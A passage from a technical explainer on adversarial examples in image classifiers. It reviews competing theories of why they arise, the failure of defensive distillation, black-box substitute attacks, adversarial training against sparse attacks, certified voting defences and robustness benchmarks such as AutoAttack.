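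The online journal *Distill* published several responses in 2019. Goh checked whether the attack had also added robust features to the images. He found that such features explained part of the accuracy when the target classes were random, but he found no sign of them when the target was always the next class. Wallace trained a network without using any attack. His training images were ones that a partly trained network had misclassified, and he used its wrong answers as the labels. The new network still classified about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. He concluded that a network can learn from another network's errors in general, so the original result might not be specific to adversarial changes.

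In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A new network trained on these examples with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about real images, which means that such changes carry no information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. The two results are consistent, and they suggest why only some examples transfer, since two networks can learn the same pattern from the data but are unlikely to develop the same flaw by chance during training.

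### Dents in the decision boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) give a different explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture natural images as lying on a thin sheet that takes up a small part of the input space. They propose that a network first learns a boundary that runs close to the sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by moving an image a short distance off the sheet. The change looks like noise because it leads away from all natural images, including those of the target class.

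Shamir and colleagues say that this also explains the relabelling experiment. Suppose the boundary lies slightly above the sheet at cats and slightly below it at dogs, and everything above the boundary counts as "dog". The attack moves a cat above the boundary, where it is labelled "dog", and a dog below the boundary, where it is labelled "cat". The original boundary fits these new labels, so a new network trained on them may learn a similar boundary and classify ordinary images correctly. But a flat boundary along the sheet would also fit the new labels, and it would not separate ordinary cats from ordinary dogs. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a further reason why training would produce the dented boundary rather than the flat one.

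As evidence, Shamir and colleagues report that attacks confined to an estimate of the sheet needed much larger changes than unrestricted ones. However, almost any restriction has this effect. By Godfrey and colleagues' rule, an attacker who can use only 30 random directions out of 3,072 needs a change about ten times as large in L2 norm. A fair test would compare attacks confined to the sheet with attacks confined to a random set of directions of the same dimension. Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on video, proposed an alternative explanation without dents, in which the network responds very steeply in directions along which natural images hardly vary. The sphere experiments also count against the sheet, at least as a general theory, because the attack there found errors without leaving the surface on which the data lie.

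### More features than neurons

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Each feature then slightly affects the measured values of others. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the measured value for "dog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything that looks like a dog.

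Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition is linked to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests this link with three experiments. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in a ResNet-18. The paper concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor". It argues that adversarial changes look like noise because they act through many features that are unrelated to the target but share its neurons.

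*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also uses artificial networks with a controlled amount of superposition. It finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable and that the arrangement of the features predicts which changes an attack will use. Networks that arrange their features similarly should then have similar weaknesses, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

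In both papers, the direct evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the artificial networks. The ResNet-18 experiment used adversarial training to change robustness and then measured superposition, so the training could have affected each separately. Superposition also can't be necessary for adversarial examples in general, because the single-step attack fools a one-layer digit classifier, which has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features.

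### Which explanations compete?

The explanations based on linearity and non-robust features are compatible. In the example of the slightly brighter dog photographs, the pattern is real information, and a linear classifier can use it only by adding up thousands of weak signals, just as an attacker can add up thousands of small changes. Superposition is compatible with both, since a deep network could store many such patterns in overlapping directions. The relation between noise and distance is consistent with all three explanations, because it holds whatever caused the errors.

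Overfitting and non-robust features are rival explanations of any particular adversarial change. A new network can learn something about real images from a change that comes from a useful pattern, but not from one that comes from overfitting. The relabelling experiments have found changes of both kinds, but they haven't established how common each is in ordinary attacks. Training on much more data would help to separate the two, because adversarial examples caused by overfitting should become rarer or need larger changes, while those that come from useful patterns should remain.

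The dimpled manifold and non-robust features accounts differ on what is in the adversarial changes that move an image off the sheet of natural images. In the dimpled manifold account, the changes only move the image a short way across a nearby decision boundary, so a network with a very different boundary should learn nothing about the target class from them. In the non-robust features account, the changes contain real patterns, so even a very different kind of network should be able to learn from them.

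The inevitability theorems conflict with any account in which better training could solve the problem. If a network matched the accuracy of today's best and stayed correct on a set of images under every change within a given budget, that would show that the theorems don't apply to those images at that budget. The missing experiment on superposition is to reduce it in a large image classifier without adversarial training, then measure the distance to the nearest error. If that distance stayed the same, superposition couldn't be the main cause.

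## Which defences and tests came out of this work, and have they held up?

JSMA led directly to two lines of work. In 2015, its inventors used it to test a defence called defensive distillation, which failed within a year. In 2016, they used the Jacobian again to attack networks whose weights they couldn't see, showing that hiding a network's weights doesn't protect it.

Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, comes from the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues, who gave adversarial training its standard form, cite the JSMA paper, but their attack repeats the gradient sign step and uses no saliency map. The standard tests, AutoAttack and RobustBench, come from the same line of work. Researchers also adapted the idea of using gradients to choose what to change for attacks on text models, where they use gradients to pick words to replace.

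### Defensive distillation

The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, can have an extra setting called the temperature, T:

Fᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ e^(zₗ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. Ordinary networks use T = 1, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 98.2% at T = 1 and 51.0% at T = 100.

Distillation originally meant training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to two networks of the same size:

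1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Replace the label of each training image with the first network's probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these new labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

They expected the new labels to stop the network from fitting the training images too tightly, and the high temperature to reduce the slopes that attackers use. With the logits held fixed, it does reduce them:

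∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ Fₗ · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The factor 1/T makes every slope smaller. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the network would stay less sensitive after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

To test the defence, they ran JSMA on 100 images per dataset with nine targets each, and let it change at most 112 features.

| Training | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
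|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed the accuracy on unaltered test images by less than 1.4 percentage points. On MNIST, the average share of features that JSMA changed rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. This ninefold rise probably reflects the attack's limit more than the network's robustness, because the attack had to stop at 14.29% and almost every attempt failed.

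Another measurement gave a clue to the real cause. At T = 100, the average slope was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of lower sensitivity. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and can't represent anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of these slopes may have rounded to zero.

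### Why distillation failed

During training at T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large to produce confident outputs. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

These large logits remain when the temperature goes back to 1. In a two-class problem, if the correct class's logit is 5 higher, the other class has a probability of 0.7%. If it is 500 higher, that probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The slopes of the probabilities also become zero, so JSMA can't rank the pixels. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so it doesn't move the decision boundary.

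Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T before computing the slopes. They also subtracted the two parts of the saliency score instead of multiplying them, and changed one pixel at a time. Since probabilities add up to 1, their new score ranks pixels by the target's slope. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the difference doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

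Their later attacks, one for each norm, succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The average size of the change shows how far distillation moved the boundary:

| Images and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed (L0) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed (L0) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
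| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That roughly fits the MNIST results, where the distances grew by at most a quarter, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L-infinity distances grew by about 80%. The changes needed were still tiny, and the gain was far smaller than JSMA had suggested. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as in the original experiment, but the average L2 distance to an adversarial example hardly changed (its correlation with temperature was −0.05).

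In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method. Dividing the logits by T should have made that attack work too, but it didn't, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't find out why.

### Gradient masking

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training examples, is an extreme case. Its label changes only at the boundaries between classes, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

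They count distillation, their own defence, as gradient masking, and so does the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The survey also mentions a later version of distillation that addresses the original's numerical problems.

One practical way to detect gradient masking is to find out why an attack fails, as Carlini and Wagner did with the rounded slopes. The other is to make adversarial examples on an undefended network and try them on the defended one. Examples that barely cross the boundary often don't transfer, so Carlini and Wagner required the wrong class's logit to lead by a set amount. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks once the lead was 20, and from an ordinary network to a distilled one once it was 40.

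### Copying a network from its answers

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only labels, not probabilities, and starts with very few images. The hard part is choosing which inputs to send to the target. They tried random noise, but the substitutes trained on it didn't learn to imitate the target.

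They therefore let the substitute's own Jacobian choose:

1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target network for their labels.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each image x with label c, create a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓ Fc(x)), where F is the substitute and λ is a small step such as 0.1.
5. Add the new images to the collection and go back to step 2.

The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the attacker uses the altered images to query the target. Each image is shifted in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's response helps to correct the substitute where its boundary may be wrong. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues reduced the number of queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600 by generating new images from only a random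 selection of the existing ones in later rounds.

They tried this on digit classifiers they had trained through three companies' online services, without knowing the classifiers' design or weights. They then applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitutes, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

| Service | Start of the substitute's training set | Altered images the service misclassified |
|---|---|---|
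| MetaMind | 150 MNIST test images | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 digits the researchers drew on a trackpad | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test images | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test images | 88.94% |

The attacks on Amazon and Google needed only 800 queries each. The services misclassified between 5% and 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack caused most of the errors on altered digits. A perturbation budget of 0.3 is large, but people can usually still read the digits.

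The substitute didn't have to be accurate, and the two MetaMind substitutes classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly. The substitute also didn't need the target's architecture, although removing all convolutional layers from the substitute lowered the success rate. The method works on decision trees, which have no gradients, because only the substitute needs gradients.

JSMA's examples transferred poorly when it changed few pixels. Papernot and colleagues had it keep changing pixels until it reached a set number, even after the substitute's prediction had changed. When it changed 56 pixels (7.14%), the target misclassified an average of 14.70% of the examples. The average rose to 55.53% at 224 pixels, but 224 is twice the limit that JSMA's inventors had set to keep digits readable. Changing each pixel by 0.7 instead of the full range roughly halved the transfer rate.

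Substitutes also defeated distillation. The fast gradient sign method failed when Papernot and colleagues ran it directly on distilled networks, but the inputs it produced on an ordinary substitute fooled those networks at every temperature they tested. Hiding a network's gradients therefore fails, as hiding its weights does, because the attacker can get usable gradients from another network with a similar boundary.

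### Searching the budget during training

Adversarial training tries to move the boundary itself. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

θ is the weights, J is the loss, and the average runs over the training images x with labels y. The inner part looks for the most harmful change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. In practice, the training program runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the results. An attack of 20 steps needs 20 extra gradient computations per batch, so training takes many times longer.

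The quality of the inner search matters. Papernot and colleagues tested an early form of adversarial training that used the single-step method:

| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Success of a direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker with full access can also train a substitute, so attacks on the first network can succeed at least 38.54% of the time. When a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the gradients are probably misleading. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes avoids this problem. But all of these attacks took only one step, so the low rates in the third row don't establish that the network was robust.

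Even with a strong inner search, the protection depends on the budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent from three random starts.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
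| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Doubling the attacker's budget removed nearly all of the second network's protection. The third network was slightly more robust even at the smaller budget, but lost 1.6 points of ordinary accuracy. These results come from one small architecture and one attack, so stronger attacks could lower the robustness figures.

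### Why small changes are the wrong practice for sparse attacks

Training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 uses only images in which no feature has changed by more than about 0.03. A sparse attack can change a feature from 0 to 1, which puts the image far outside that budget even if no other feature changes.

Two linear classifiers show how much this can matter. Classifier A has 3,072 weights of 0.01, while classifier B has 20 weights of 1 and ignores every other feature. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on a typical image under both classifiers.

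| Change | Largest effect on A | Largest effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature by up to 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 20 features by up to 1 | 0.2 | 20 |

Both withstand the small changes, and B looks slightly safer. But an attacker who can set three of B's features to any value in their range can reverse its answer. For a linear classifier, the effect of an L-infinity attack of a given size depends only on the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training against it doesn't discourage a network from relying on a few features. This fits the earlier finding that the sparse attack σ-zero fooled an L-infinity-trained network on 97% of CIFAR-10 images by changing at most 50 features.

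### Training against sparse attacks

The obvious remedy is to use a sparse attack in the inner search, but good sparse attacks need many steps. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried training with a one-step attack. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change 20 pixels, or up to 60 features.

Plain training with a one-step attack failed against stronger attacks. One network trained this way correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but 0% of images altered by stronger attacks. It had learned to recognise the marks of its training attack, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

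With other norms, this happens when a one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling down the one-step changes, but the network still classified at least 69% of the images correctly at every scale. The stronger attacks changed very different pixels. The researchers concluded that the one-step attack fails mainly because it changes the wrong pixels, which explains why remedies that adjust the size of the change don't help much.

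Sparse attacks also make training unstable, because a small adjustment to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful one and abruptly change the training signal. Two perturbations that each change 360 features, a budget used in sparse training, can be √720 ≈ 27 apart in L2 distance, compared with at most 3.5 for two perturbations within the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Zhong and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and found it higher for sparse attacks than for attacks under the other norms, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel.

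Their solution smooths the loss in two ways. They train the network on a mixture of unaltered and altered images, using labels based partly on its own earlier predictions, which are less extreme than a label of 100% for one class. They also add random noise to the training images. Defensive distillation also used such soft labels, but these researchers tested their network with attacks that don't rely on its gradients.

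| Training method | Steps in the training attack | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1 | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 20 | 36.2% |
| TRADES, an existing method that mixes both losses | 1 | 31.0% |
| TRADES | 20 | 61.7% |
| TRADES with extra soft labels and noise | 1 | 63.0% |
| TRADES with extra soft labels and noise | 20 | 65.5% |

The soft labels mattered most. Adding them to plain one-step training gave 29.3%, while mixing in unaltered images without soft labels gave only 2.6%. The best one-step version took 50 minutes to train, compared with 5 hours and 22 minutes for the best 20-step version.

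The one-step network had higher robust accuracy than the 20-step TRADES network (63.0% against 61.7%) but classified fewer unaltered images correctly (82.5% against 89.8%). Zhong's group also helped to develop the combined attack used in the test. Still, the one-step network kept 63% accuracy with up to 60 changed features, while the L-infinity-trained network kept roughly 3% at 50. Differences between the attacks are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

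### Certificates from voting on subsets

A counting argument can prove robustness to sparse changes without analysing the network's weights. The network classifies many random subsets of the features, each time with all the others blanked out, and the most common class becomes the final prediction. An attacker who changes a few features can only affect the classifications whose subsets contain at least one of them.

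Suppose an input has six features and the classifier votes once on every pair. Of the 15 votes, 13 are for "7" and 2 are for "1". Each feature belongs to five pairs, so changing one feature can switch at most five votes. "7" would still win by at least 8 to 7, whatever the attacker does to the feature and whatever the network has learned. Changing two features can affect nine votes, which is enough to reverse the result, so the proof covers only one changed feature.

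For n features, subsets of size k and r changed features, the share of subsets that contain none of the changed ones is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The remaining share, which we can call Δ, is all the attacker can influence. The winner is safe if its lead over every other class is more than 2Δ, because each switched vote takes one from the winner and may give one to a rival.

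With 40-pixel subsets of a 784-pixel MNIST image, changing five pixels affects 23.1% of the subsets. A class with more than 73.1% of the votes is therefore safe against any change to five pixels. With 14 changed pixels, the attacker can affect more than half of the subsets, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Smaller subsets would extend the guarantee to more pixels, but each vote would be based on fewer pixels and the votes would be more divided.

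An MNIST image has about 10⁶⁷ subsets of 40 pixels, so the classifier estimates the vote from a random sample. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Unlike the exact verifiers, this method works for a network of any size, but its guarantee covers only the vote, not the original network's output on the whole image.

### Why one attack isn't a test

Distillation and the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality both looked strong because one kind of attack failed against them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly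 chosen squares of the image without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

Fixed settings prevent researchers from testing their own defence with a weak version of an attack, even by accident. Using different attacks helps because some fail badly on certain classifiers, though Croce and Hein found that at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeed on different images, so together they find more errors.

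For example, in sparse training, Zhong and colleagues' plain 20-step network kept a robust accuracy of 75.3% against the strongest of three white-box attacks, but the gradient-free search Sparse-RS reduced it to 36.2%. Testing only with gradients would therefore have given at least twice the true figure. On their best one-step network, the strongest single attack left 65.4% and the combination left 63.0%, so combining attacks made little difference there.

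RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published defences so that all of them face the same test. It included more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defence, it lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best available estimate, since another attack may find errors that AutoAttack misses. Salvatore and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, including the one with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Adversarial training has therefore raised robust accuracy well above the 0% of ordinary networks, but even this network fails on many images after changes that people can hardly see.

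Some researchers also record what happens at each step of an attack, because robust accuracy doesn't show how the attack succeeds or fails. In August 2026, Durgule did this for the three Fashion-MNIST networks, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness.

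This comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the loss curves with a budget of 0.1, but the two accuracies come from a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so we'd expect similar loss curves. The same problem affects the claim that the number of steps before the first error separates the networks clearly. Based on the accuracies at 0.1, about 85% of the first network's correctly classified images and 89% of the second's should survive the whole attack without an error.

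The gradients differed at the same budget. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2. A network can therefore be robust without a steady gradient, and an unsteady gradient doesn't prove gradient masking. But an unsteady gradient makes a gradient attack more likely to miss adversarial inputs, and Durgule didn't run AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients.
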